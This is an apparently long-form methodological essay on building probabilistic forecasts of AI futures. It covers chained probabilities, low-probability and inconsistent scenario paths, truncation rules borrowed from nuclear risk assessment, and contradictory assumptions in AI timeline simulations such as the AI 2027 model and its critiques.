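Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives 0.4%. The five technical steps alone give 1.1%, so the result would be low even without wars, pandemics or new regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". To reach 10%, the ten steps would need to average about 79%, compared with 58% in their table.

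In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter objects that people can multiply probabilities only if the events are independent, and that many of these events are positively correlated. The first claim is wrong, because the product is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities are conditional in this way. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world, but also has a higher risk of war.

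The commenter's example still raises a fair doubt about the numbers. The cost of running AGI and the number of chips it requires both depend on how much computing power it needs, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If the cost has already fallen below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs relatively little computing power, which makes mass production easier. The 46% for production may therefore be too low. Raising it to 100% would only lift the result to 0.9%, so the objection matters much only if several figures need such corrections. For example, making each of the five technical figures a third higher would give 1.7%.

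The other common objection is that a chain leaves out alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the steps general, and that their one strong assumption is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. General steps cover many routes, but a step can still be unnecessary in some worlds. For example, if there were a separate 30% chance that copies of an AI system could pool what they learn, so that no single copy had to learn faster than a person, the learning step would rise from 40% to 58%, and the final result from 0.4% to 0.6%.

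The commenters knew of only a few other forecasts made by multiplying a long chain of probabilities, including one about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. One commenter wanted more examples before deciding whether the method tends to produce bad estimates. So a small product from a long chain is weak evidence that a path is nearly impossible, and no evidence that its parts contradict each other.

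A modeller can check a path for tension by dividing its probability by the product of its states' separate probabilities. A ratio below 1 means that the states occur together less often than they would if they were independent. The two paths that *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* calls contradictory have ratios of about 0.30 (0.65% against 2.2%) and 0.44 (0.76% against 1.7%), which indicate moderate tension rather than contradiction.

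### When the judgement of inconsistency may be wrong

A modeller who suspects that a path is impossible, but isn't sure, can work out its probability from that doubt. The reasoning comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), who discuss in *Probing the Improbable* the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. They point out that such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event X is

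P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

If a sound argument would make the path impossible, the first term is zero. This leaves a simple rule:

path probability = P(judgement is wrong) × P(path | judgement is wrong)

Suppose the modeller judges constrained progress with centralised development impossible, but there is a 10% chance that this judgement is wrong. If the combination would have a probability of 7% in that case, its overall probability is 0.7%. To keep the single-dimension figures from *AI Futures* unchanged, the modeller would set the other three combinations at 8.2% for constrained, distributed worlds, 77.2% for fast, centralised worlds and 13.9% for fast, distributed worlds.

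Ord and his co-authors separate three ways for an argument to fail: a wrong theory, a wrong model of the problem or a mistake in the calculation. Any of these can spoil a judgement that a scenario path is inconsistent. The theory that rivals catch up with a slow leader may be wrong, "centralised" may turn out to include a group of three firms, or someone may have typed the wrong letter. The labels in *All 64 Scenarios Detailed* suggest that a 10% chance of error is too low for unchecked judgements, since neither of the two paths it calls contradictory contradicts itself.

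The second factor needs its own estimate. The 7% is roughly the figure for independent states, but showing that two states can occur together does not show that they are independent. If rivals still usually caught up, for example, only 30% of slow worlds might be centralised. The pair would then have a probability of 2.7% if the judgement were wrong, and 0.27% overall. If the single-dimension figures stay the same, the bounds on the pair put the overall probability between 0 and 0.89%.

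The 0.7% is the probability of the pair as a whole, so in a 64-path model the modeller has to divide it among the 16 paths that contain the pair, an average of about 0.04% each. Giving each path 0.7% would bring their total to 11.2%, more than the 8.9% available for all slow progress.

The rule takes an ordinary weighted average over two possibilities, and the choice of average affects the result. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum essay about uncertainty in a chain of AI risk estimates, reports a headline risk of 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of many simulated forecasts. A commenter objects that this is the wrong way to average over different worlds we might live in. The doubtful path supports the objection, because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of the values is zero. A 90% belief that the path is impossible would therefore make the average zero, despite the 10% belief that it is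 possible.

The same reasoning applies to the forecast for 2043. The contest's judges had put the probability of AGI by then between about 10% and 45%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ten-step framework is flawed, in which case the judges' lowest figure is right. The framework's forecast of 0.4% then becomes 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.4%. Most of that total comes from doubt about the framework, and the total is already above the 1% in the paper's title.

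### Why true contradictions stay at zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice that nobody should assign a probability of 0 or 1 to a statement unless logic alone makes it false or true. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley's reason was that Bayes' theorem updates a belief by multiplying its earlier probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. A forecaster who gave zero probability to constrained progress with centralised development would, by the theorem, still have to call it impossible after watching it last for ten years.

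Lindley's exception for logic keeps real contradictions at zero probability. If "constrained" means by definition that AI cannot do most office work, a constrained path in which AI does that work has no chance of being possible, so the rule for doubtful labels also gives zero.

A modeller who is unsure whether two complicated definitions exclude each other can give the path a provisional probability, but only until someone checks the definitions.

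Sometimes the check shows that a definition was too loose. The modeller may have meant that no AI system can do most office work *without supervision*, in which case supervised systems could do most of it in a constrained world. The path still has zero probability under the old definition, but it can have a positive probability under the new one, and the modeller has to estimate that probability afresh.

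## When a low-probability path can be dropped

A path with a probability of 0.7% or 2% may not be worth the work of keeping. Someone has to describe it, update it and explain it to readers, and few people will study a forecast with hundreds of such paths. Modellers who drop one can delete it and rescale the remaining probabilities, merge it into a similar path, pool it with others under the heading "other", or keep it as a stress test without a probability. Each option affects the forecast differently.

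### Where the probability goes

If the deleted paths had a total probability of D, a remaining path with probability P is rescaled to

P / (1 − D)

This is the path's probability assuming none of the deleted paths happens. That assumption is correct for paths that contradict themselves, which cannot happen, but not for paths that are merely unlikely.

If 30% of slow worlds were centralised, constrained progress with centralised development would have a probability of 2.7%. The table compares deleting this path with merging it into either of two neighbouring paths.

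| | Full forecast | Delete and rescale | Merge into constrained, distributed | Merge into fast, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, centralised | 2.7% | – | – | – |
| Constrained, distributed | 6.2% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| Fast, centralised | 75.2% | 77.3% | 75.2% | 77.9% |
| Fast, distributed | 15.9% | 16.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| *All constrained* | 8.9% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% |
| *All centralised* | 77.9% | 77.3% | 75.2% | 77.9% |

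Deleting this path and rescaling the rest cuts the probability of constrained progress by more than a quarter, because the path made up 30% of it. This happens even though rescaling raises the probability of each remaining path by less than 3% of its value.

Merging a low-probability path with another leaves the remaining paths unchanged, but the effect on the forecast depends on which path it is merged with. Merging it with the other slow path keeps the forecast of slow progress right but understates centralisation, while merging it with the other centralised path keeps the forecast of centralisation right but understates slow progress. Merging is safe only for questions that have the same answer in both merged paths.

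CFG used a looser test for its planning scenarios. Within its US–China rivalry scenario, for example, it asked whether open-weight models or a solution to alignment would change what policymakers needed to decide. If not, it merged the variant into another scenario. CFG acknowledges that this grouping lost some nuances, which is acceptable in planning scenarios but could make a forecast wrong.

Pooling a path does not change the others. The 2.7% moves to "other", and a reader who knows what that category contains can still work out that constrained progress has a probability between 6.2% and 8.9%. The modeller should keep this category separate from futures that nobody has thought of, because a pooled path still has a known probability after its description is dropped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes unidentified accident scenarios under "completeness uncertainty" in its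 glossary of risk terms, and says nobody can quantify that uncertainty.

In a stress test, planners ask how a policy would fare if the path happened, regardless of how likely it is. The forecast must still include the path's probability, and "other" is usually the best place for it. A modeller who deleted the path and rescaled the remaining probabilities would be treating it as impossible in the forecast while asking planners to prepare for it.

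### Limits per path and limits on the total

The simplest truncation rule is to drop every path below some probability, such as 1%. That rule would drop forty paths at 0.5% each, which together make up 20% of the probability. Rescaling the remaining paths to total 100% would then raise each one's probability by a quarter. The 24 bottom-tier paths in *All 64 Scenarios Detailed*, each below 0.5%, could total almost 12%.

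The effect of a per-path limit also depends on how finely the modeller describes the future. A path with a probability of 1.2% passes a 1% limit. If the modeller adds a dimension that splits it into two equally likely versions, each has a probability of 0.6% and both fail, although nobody's beliefs have changed. In a model with 512 combinations, the average path has a probability of about 0.2%, so a 1% limit could remove most of the model.

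Dropping low-probability paths affects rare states most, because every path that contains one starts with a low probability. If the six dimensions in *AI Futures* are treated as independent and their probabilities are multiplied, constrained progress has a total probability of 8.9%, spread over 32 paths, only one of which reaches 1%. A 1% limit would drop 39 of the 64 paths, with a total probability of 12.7%, and rescaling the rest would leave constrained progress at 1.3%. The one remaining constrained path is centralised, so the truncated model would imply that constrained progress always comes with centralised development.

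A better rule limits the total probability of the dropped paths. The modeller drops paths from least to most likely, stopping before their combined probability exceeds the limit. With a 1% limit, the modeller could drop only two of the forty paths at 0.5%. In the independent version of the 64-path model, the same limit would drop twelve paths, and the probability of constrained progress would fall only to 8.0%.

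A limit on the total probability dropped also limits how much the forecast can change. If the dropped paths have a total probability of D, deleting them and rescaling the rest changes the probability of any event by at most D, because the deletion subtracts at most D and the rescaling adds at most D. This is reassuring for common events but not for rare ones, since under a 1% limit an event with a probability of 0.8% could disappear from the forecast. The modeller should therefore also compare each state's probability before and after the cut.

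### When a dropped path changes a decision

Probability alone cannot show whether a path is safe to drop, because a rare path may be very costly. Suppose a path with a 2% probability would cost 500, in any unit, while the other paths cost 5 on average. The expected cost is

0.02 × 500 + 0.98 × 5 = 14.9

Without the path, it is 5. Two percent of the probability accounted for about two thirds of the expected cost.

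Suppose a government can buy a safeguard for 8 that would cut the cost of the bad path from 500 to 5. The expected cost with the safeguard is 8 + 5 = 13, which is less than the 14.9 without it, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the forecast leaves out the bad path, the expected cost is 13 with the safeguard and 5 without it, so the safeguard seems not worth buying. At a price of 12, the government would turn it down under either forecast, so dropping the path would not change this decision.

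A path matters to a choice only if the options perform differently in it, so a path can also be dropped when choosing a policy if nothing the government does would affect it. If the path costs 500 under every policy, dropping it makes the expected cost far too low but doesn't change which policy is best.

The possible error has a general limit. Let K be the average loss in the paths that the modeller keeps and M the average loss in those dropped. The full expected loss is (1 − D) × K + D × M, but after deletion and rescaling it is simply K. The error is therefore D × (M − K). Both averages must lie between the smallest and the largest possible loss, so

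error ≤ D × (largest loss − smallest loss)

If every other path in the example costs exactly 5, the limit is 0.02 × (500 − 5) = 9.9, which equals the actual error. If some of the other paths cost nothing, the limit is 10.

A modeller can also use the formula to set a truncation limit, by dividing the acceptable error by the range of losses. If losses range from 0 to 500 and an error of 0.5 is acceptable, the dropped paths can hold at most 0.5 / 500, or 0.1%, of the total probability. The 2% path has twenty times that probability, so it is too likely to drop. The formula can't be used when nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, as with paths that might end in human extinction. The modeller then has to keep the path or argue separately that no available policy would affect it.

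Merging the costly path with a neighbouring one causes the same error as deleting it if the modeller gives it the neighbour's loss. Pooling it into an "other" category at least leaves readers a warning. If they know that "other" has a 2% probability and could cost anything from 0 to 500, they can calculate that the overall expected cost lies between 4.9 and 14.9, and may ask what the category contains.

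### How nuclear engineers truncate

Nuclear engineers have to drop far more combinations of events than AI modellers do. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they identify the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each would occur, and add these estimates to get the core damage frequency. They use one procedure for combinations that cannot happen and another for those that are only rare. For example, one risk assessment on the NRC website lists a "Mutually Exclusive" file separately from its fault tree and data files.

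A reactor can't be at full power and shut down at the same time, and if two pumps take turns, they are not both the one on duty. Jung and Park (2022), in *Balanced Fault Tree Modelling of Alternating Operation Systems in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, show what happens if the software keeps such impossible pairs. Their simplest case has three operating states, which apply 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a 90% chance of failure in each. The chance of failure overall is obviously 90%. But a program that treats the states as independent events calculates

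1 − (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.18) = 0.67

because it subtracts overlaps between states that never overlap. Truncation would not correct this. The program gives the impossible pairing of the first two states a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, far above any sensible limit for rare events.

Jung and Park found the same error in a model of a cooling system with four pumps. Leaving the impossible pairs in made the estimated core damage frequency from earthquakes about 16% too low. It did not visibly change the estimate for failures that start inside the plant, because those events are so rare that their overlaps barely affect the total. They fix the error by turning the states into a chain of conditional questions, such as whether the first pump is on duty and, if not, whether the second is. The impossible pairs then cancel out. In an AI model, a single dimension for who leads avoids the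 problem.

Engineers drop rare combinations that fall below a truncation limit. Dezfuli (1984) describes the usual practice at the time as choosing this limit subjectively. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC now tells analysts to choose a limit that does not eliminate significant accident sequences, and at which the results are "stable with respect to further reduction in the truncation value". In practice, analysts lower the limit and recalculate until the results stop changing. The instruction doesn't specify how small a change counts as stable.

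The independent version of the 64-path model shows how the test would work for an AI forecast.

| Limit per path | Paths dropped | Probability dropped | Constrained progress after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0% | 8.9% |

The answer more than triples when the limit falls from 1% to 0.5%, so neither limit passes. It changes little below 0.1%. Some results settle at higher limits than others. At the 1% limit, the probability of centralised development is already 82.6%, fairly close to the full model's 77.9%, so a modeller who checked only that figure might think the limit nearly good enough. In *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, Čepin found a similar problem in nuclear models, where truncation can cause large relative errors in importance measures, which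 show how much each component matters to the risk. In some of his examples, adding requirements to the choice of limit cut those errors by more than a factor of ten.

Nuclear engineers also measure a combination against the total risk rather than against all possible futures. The NRC glossary quotes a 2009 industry standard that counts an accident sequence as significant if it is among the most frequent sequences that together make up 95% of the core damage frequency for a type of hazard, or if it contributes more than 1% by itself. The standard has a newer edition, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). By the 2009 measure, the 2% path that costs 500 would count as significant because it contributes 10 of the 14.9 in expected cost. An AI modeller could similarly limit the dropped paths' share of expected loss.

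Core damage frequencies also don't have to add up to 100%, unlike the probabilities in an AI forecast. When engineers leave out a rare failure, the total is slightly lower, but they don't have to rescale the other frequencies, so the omission doesn't make any other accident look more likely.

Nuclear risk analysts truncate mainly because their models are very large, and that need has weakened. A speaker in the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* described a diagram with 37,000 nodes that encodes a billion combinations of failures, and said its creator had solved a very large model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland exactly, with no truncation. A forecast with 64 or 512 paths is far smaller, so its modeller can keep every path in the calculation and shorten only the list that readers see, grouping the rest as "other".

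### Planning sets without probabilities

Scenario planners often leave out probabilities. CFG decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think about each possible future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than about which future was most likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for demanding scenarios even when they are unlikely. They warn that people tend to plan for comfortable futures that seem probable, and argue that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

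Reactor designers have relied on a similar idea. The NRC glossary describes a "structuralist" approach in which a plant that can withstand the worst credible accidents counts as protected against all credible ones. It contrasts this with using risk assessment to measure and reduce uncertainty, which avoids relying on safety margins that may be too cautious. The structuralist approach works best when dangers differ mainly in size, as earthquakes do, but AI scenarios differ in kind. A government that has prepared for a sudden leap in AI capabilities may have no plan for a slow-moving monopoly, which calls for competition policy rather than emergency powers. Someone also still has to decide which accidents or scenarios are credible, which is a rough judgement of probability.

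The main objection to a set of scenarios without probabilities is that a government with a limited budget can't use it to decide what to do first. Suppose the government can afford only one of two preparations, which have the same price. One would prevent a loss of 500 in a slow, centralised world, and the other would prevent a loss of 300 in an arms race. The first is the better choice only if its scenario is more than 60% as likely as the arms race. Either way, the government acts as if it had a view on that ratio, and writing the view down would let others challenge it.

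Readers may also assign their own probabilities. Someone who treated CFG's ten endings as equally likely would give its two Plateau endings a combined 20%, compared with the appliedAI Institute's 5%.

Defenders of such sets can answer that a bare probability is often no more useful. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance doesn't tell an official whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies and setting triggers for revisiting a plan. For example, if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. Planners also don't need to rank the scenarios by likelihood to choose a preparation that helps in nearly every one. These points justify adding conditional forecasts and triggers, but they don't help a government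 choose between two preparations that each work in only one scenario.

Planners can often decide by judging whether a path's probability is above or below a break-even value, which is easier than choosing between 0.7% and 0.9%. The safeguard that costs 8 and saves 495 is worth buying if the bad path has a probability above 8 / 495, or about 1.6%. If the bad path were constrained progress with centralised development, the earlier estimate of 0.7% would be too low to justify the safeguard. The chance that the pair had been wrongly judged impossible would have to be at least 23%, not 10%, for the safeguard to be worth buying.

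## Contradictory assumptions inside AI timeline simulations

A modeller can inspect 64 paths one at a time. But many forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone come from simulations with thousands of runs, and readers see only a median and a range. Contradictory assumptions are harder to find in these simulations because nobody describes each run.

Forecasters give each uncertain quantity in a timeline simulation a range. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates when an AI milestone would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is the forecast probability that it arrives by that year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, for example, summarises 10,000 sets of parameter values for Tom Davidson's model of how AI could automate the economy.

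A simulation that draws each parameter independently can produce combinations that hardly anyone would choose. Suppose one parameter sets how fast AI improves at coding and another sets how fast it improves at "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments. With independent draws, 1% of runs, or 100 in 10,000, have coding in the fastest tenth of its range and research taste in the slowest tenth. A forecaster may find this hard to believe, since the same advances would probably help both skills. If both parameters are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, fewer than one run in 10,000 has this combination.

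### Rival assumptions and incompatible ones

Separate runs of a simulation can contradict each other without harm. A forecaster who doesn't know whether AI progress will speed up or slow down needs runs that assume each. But a single run that assumes both for the same period is an error, because it describes no possible future.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" kept rival assumptions separate. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI system with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and compared several answers based on biology. Cotra gave a weight of 5% to the lifetime hypothesis, which started from the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood (about 10²⁴ operations), and 10% to the evolution hypothesis, which started from all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution (about 10⁴¹). Three hypotheses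 based on neural networks shared 65%, and one based on the genome had 10%. The last 10% covered the possibility that all of these were too low.

The combined forecast is the average of the forecasts under each hypothesis, using these weights. Its median was about 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Averaging the hypotheses themselves would have been a mistake, because the logarithmic midpoint between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ is about 10³²·⁵, and neither the lifetime nor the evolution argument gives any reason to expect that figure.

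### The AI 2027 model and its three curves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. To support its dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

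Their simpler model extends the trend in AI time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Every run starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025. The run then draws a doubling time for the horizon, with a central value of 4.5 months and an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. It also draws the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central value is 10 years of work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's is 1.5 months. The model also makes smaller adjustments for the time needed to make the system cheap and fast, and for the lead of companies' internal models over their public ones.

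Each run also follows one of three curves. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two central horizons, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and no help from AI in developing better AI.

| Curve | Each doubling takes | Weight (Lifland / Jurkovic) | Months to 10 years | Months to 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 10% less time than the last | 45% / 40% | 37 | 29 |
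| Exponential | The same time | 45% / 50% | 73 | 45 |
| Subexponential | 10% more time than the last | 10% / 10% | 168 | 71 |

The rival assumptions in these simulations are legitimate, because no run combines two of them. But every run assumes that no government or company deliberately slows AI down. A modeller who used dates from these runs for a path with a treaty or strict licensing would contradict that assumption. This applies even to the slow runs, which are slow for other reasons.

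### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve has an odd property. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds T₀ / α. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the horizon would double infinitely often within 45 months. Written as a function of time, with H₀ as the starting horizon, the curve is

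H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Starting from 15 minutes, the time horizon reaches about 5 work-years after 36 months, 240 work-years after 40 months and 9 million after 44 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal put the year 2030 into the formula and got a time horizon that was negative and partly imaginary.

A run stops when it reaches the required horizon, so it never reaches infinity. As titotal concedes, the curve could still be a fair approximation up to that point, but it needs evidence that favours it over other curves that bend upwards. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* mainly argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if developers can build one with finite computing power and better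 methods, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The project adds that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so further doublings of the time horizon should be easier for an AI that has mastered them. A physicist commenting on the project's blog was unconvinced and called superexponential curves "unphysical".

The infinity argument supports a sharp rise eventually, but it doesn't show that doublings were already getting 10% easier at 15 minutes. Lifland's estimates suggest a later start. When he compared the difficulty of doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he estimated that each doubling takes about 93% as long as the previous one between hours and weeks, and about 70% as long between weeks and years. He expects the effect to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months.

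The limit T₀ / α also doesn't depend on the starting horizon. titotal reports that a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median arrival date was still 2035. The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because less capable systems improve more slowly in a superexponential model. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. For the doubling time to be 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, it would have to start at about 16 years, and the horizon would take 163 years to become infinite.

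So the starting horizon and the doubling time have to vary together. The published runs avoided a contradiction only because they all started with a 15-minute horizon. titotal also wanted the model to draw the starting horizon from a range, to reflect the error in METR's measurement. That is reasonable, but drawing it independently of the doubling time would have produced a milder form of the nanosecond problem in many superexponential runs.

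In May 2025, Lifland updated the model so that growth can become superexponential partway through a run. A quarter of the runs are superexponential from the start, a tenth are subexponential, and most of the rest switch later. titotal objects that no data supports a delayed switch and that about 90% of runs now eventually become superexponential. The update also made α uncertain, whereas it had previously been 10% in every superexponential run.

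### Assumptions that clash within one run

*Timelines Forecast* has a second model, which Lifland trusts more. It estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to overcome further obstacles, or "gaps", such as working with large codebases or without clear feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gap sizes with a positive correlation, because if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably are too. This makes very late dates more likely. Seven gaps would all fall in the hardest tenth of their ranges in one run in ten million if they were independent, but in one run in ten if they always moved together.

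Despite the correlation, the gaps and the curve were inconsistent. Lifland based his estimate for the large-codebase gap on a doubling time of about three months at that stage. But the simulation already starts from about three months when AI masters RE-Bench, well before it reaches this gap. After the eight further doublings that titotal counts, a superexponential run would be down to about 1.3 months. That run therefore uses about 1.3 months for the curve and about three months for the gap. The AI Futures Project says the criticism "might be true".

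The second model also shortened the doubling time at the RE-Bench stage, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then. It applied the shorter time to the exponential and subexponential runs too, even though an exponential run by definition has a constant doubling time before any help from AI. The project agrees that this was not ideal. The forecasters had tried to represent rival growth curves with a single central value, so runs that assumed one curve included part of the effect of another.

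A related model, which covers what happens after the superhuman coder arrives, had two values for its parameter r, which measures how much progress research effort produces as discoveries get harder to make. The AI Futures Project says r was 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. At 2.77, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 64% as long as the one before, compared with 78% at 1.56. Returns could fall from the higher value to the lower one over time, but a run that treats r as constant cannot use both.

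### Running the model backwards

One way to find hidden contradictions is to run a model into the past. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI already speeds up research and will do so more as it approaches the superhuman coder. If the speed multiplier is m₀ now and m₁ at the superhuman coder, their code set it at

m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x

where x is the share of the way covered so far. With Lifland's central values of 1.1 and 8.5, research runs at 3.06 times the normal speed at the halfway point.

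Negative values of x give the multiplier in the past. Using Jurkovic's values, titotal found an overall speed of about 0.6 in 2022 and about 1.1 in 2025. He puts the increase at 66%, though the rounded figures imply a larger one. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%. titotal calculates that matching this estimate would require a multiplier of 1.17 at the superhuman coder, a speed-up of only 17%.

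The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug. The multiplier compares research that uses AI with research that doesn't, so a value below 1 makes no sense unless early AI tools slowed researchers down. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate only the part above 1:

1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^x

This gives 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. The fix made the median date nine months later. Combined with corrections suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

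The runs started in 2025 with a multiplier above 1, so none of them displayed an impossible value, and the contradiction was not visible in the output.

Tests against METR's measurements are less clear. The superexponential curve fitted past horizons poorly before the fix and well after it. The exponential curve had fitted them fairly well, but the fix worsened its fit for the three earliest systems. The AI Futures Project admits that the superexponential curve's good fit was largely luck, since it had not run this test before publishing. It also argues that such tests should carry limited weight, because the data are one noisy trend joining three different benchmarks.

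On that last point, titotal's own curves support the project. He fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, and both matched closely. One, a version of the superexponential curve, reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. He takes this as a reason to distrust the whole exercise, while the project takes it as a reason to keep several curves. Comparing a formula with past data can expose a broken one, as it did with the speed-ups, but these data can't show which of two formulas is right when both fit them closely.

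### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. The model first simulates progress until AI can do all of a company's coding, then until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and then through any further acceleration. The forecasters draw parameters for each stage, including the doubling time, how much easier each doubling gets, the horizon needed to automate coding and how fast research taste improves.

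The AI Futures Project says it correlated the parameters for how quickly coding improves with those for how quickly research taste improves. Other parameters have a similar effect because they influence progress both before and after coding is automated. The feedback from improving research taste is at least as strong as in the central case of the AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

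Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, isn't sure about this link between early arrival and fast acceleration. He argues that if automation came later, companies would have far more computing power by then, so the acceleration might be faster. Adding a correlation can remove runs that nobody believes, but it removes likely runs if its sign is wrong.

The number of links to consider grows quickly with the number of parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters and counts 33 in the AI Futures Model. Eight parameters form 28 pairs and 33 form 528, so checking whether each pair should be independent is much easier in the smaller model. METR also warns that the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets can by itself move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

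Changing one parameter at a time can also mislead. Kokotajlo found that an exponential curve delayed the automation of coding by five years, to 2034, when he kept his other settings fixed, but he doubts that he should have done so. If "time horizon" has its ordinary meaning, an exponential curve never produces an AI that beats people at tasks of any length. Anyone who chooses that curve must therefore mean something else by the term, and the horizon needed to automate coding would also have to change.

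The new simulation starts in 2012, so forecasters can compare the early years of every run with the historical record. They used these comparisons to choose parameters. For example, Lifland's intuition about long tasks was that each doubling might take only 70% as long as the last, but he settled on a central value of 92%, partly because 70% fitted the past poorly.

The December announcement and the January 2026 corrections, which moved the forecast for the superhuman coder slightly later, leave unclear whether the simulation then rejects or reweights individual runs that conflict with present data. The published range may therefore still include such runs. The forecasters do adjust the final results by judgement. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data.

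### Rejecting and reweighting runs

Some runs have already turned out wrong. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for Davidson's model, 1% of runs had artificial general intelligence by early 2025. In the first version of the AI 2027 model, a tenth of Lifland's runs had a superhuman coder by October 2025, but in December 2025 the project was still forecasting when coding would be automated. A forecaster can reject such runs and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

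Most runs disagree with the data only by degree. For these, Bayes' theorem gives a gentler rule:

new weight of a run ∝ prior weight × likelihood

A run's likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that run's assumptions were true. Suppose 400 of 1,000 equally weighted runs have a likelihood of 0.1 and the other 600 have a likelihood of 0.8. Weighting each run by its likelihood gives the two groups total weights of 400 × 0.1 = 40 and 600 × 0.8 = 480. The 400 runs' share of the total weight falls from 40% to 40 / 520, or 7.7%. Rejection is the special case in which every likelihood is either 0 or 1.

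The same rule applies to whole hypotheses. Suppose half of the probability under Cotra's lifetime hypothesis lay on amounts of computation that developers have since used without success, and the other hypotheses assigned no probability to those amounts. The lifetime hypothesis would have a likelihood of 0.5 and the others 1, so its weight would fall from 5% to 2.6%.

Reweighting favors runs that fit past data, so it can't be relied on to remove runs that contradict themselves. A run that uses two different doubling times for the same quantity may fit past data perfectly and gain weight. The forecaster has to repair or reject such a run before comparing any run with the data.

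Selecting runs by their outcome is different from removing runs that contradict themselves. To draw a curve that matched the story in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project selected runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. These runs show what the model implies about such a world, but not how likely that world is.

### Short and disputed data

The likelihood depends on how accurate the forecaster thinks the data are. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, five and a half months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. A run with a seven-month doubling time would predict GPT-5's result almost exactly, while one with a four-month doubling time would predict 39 minutes.

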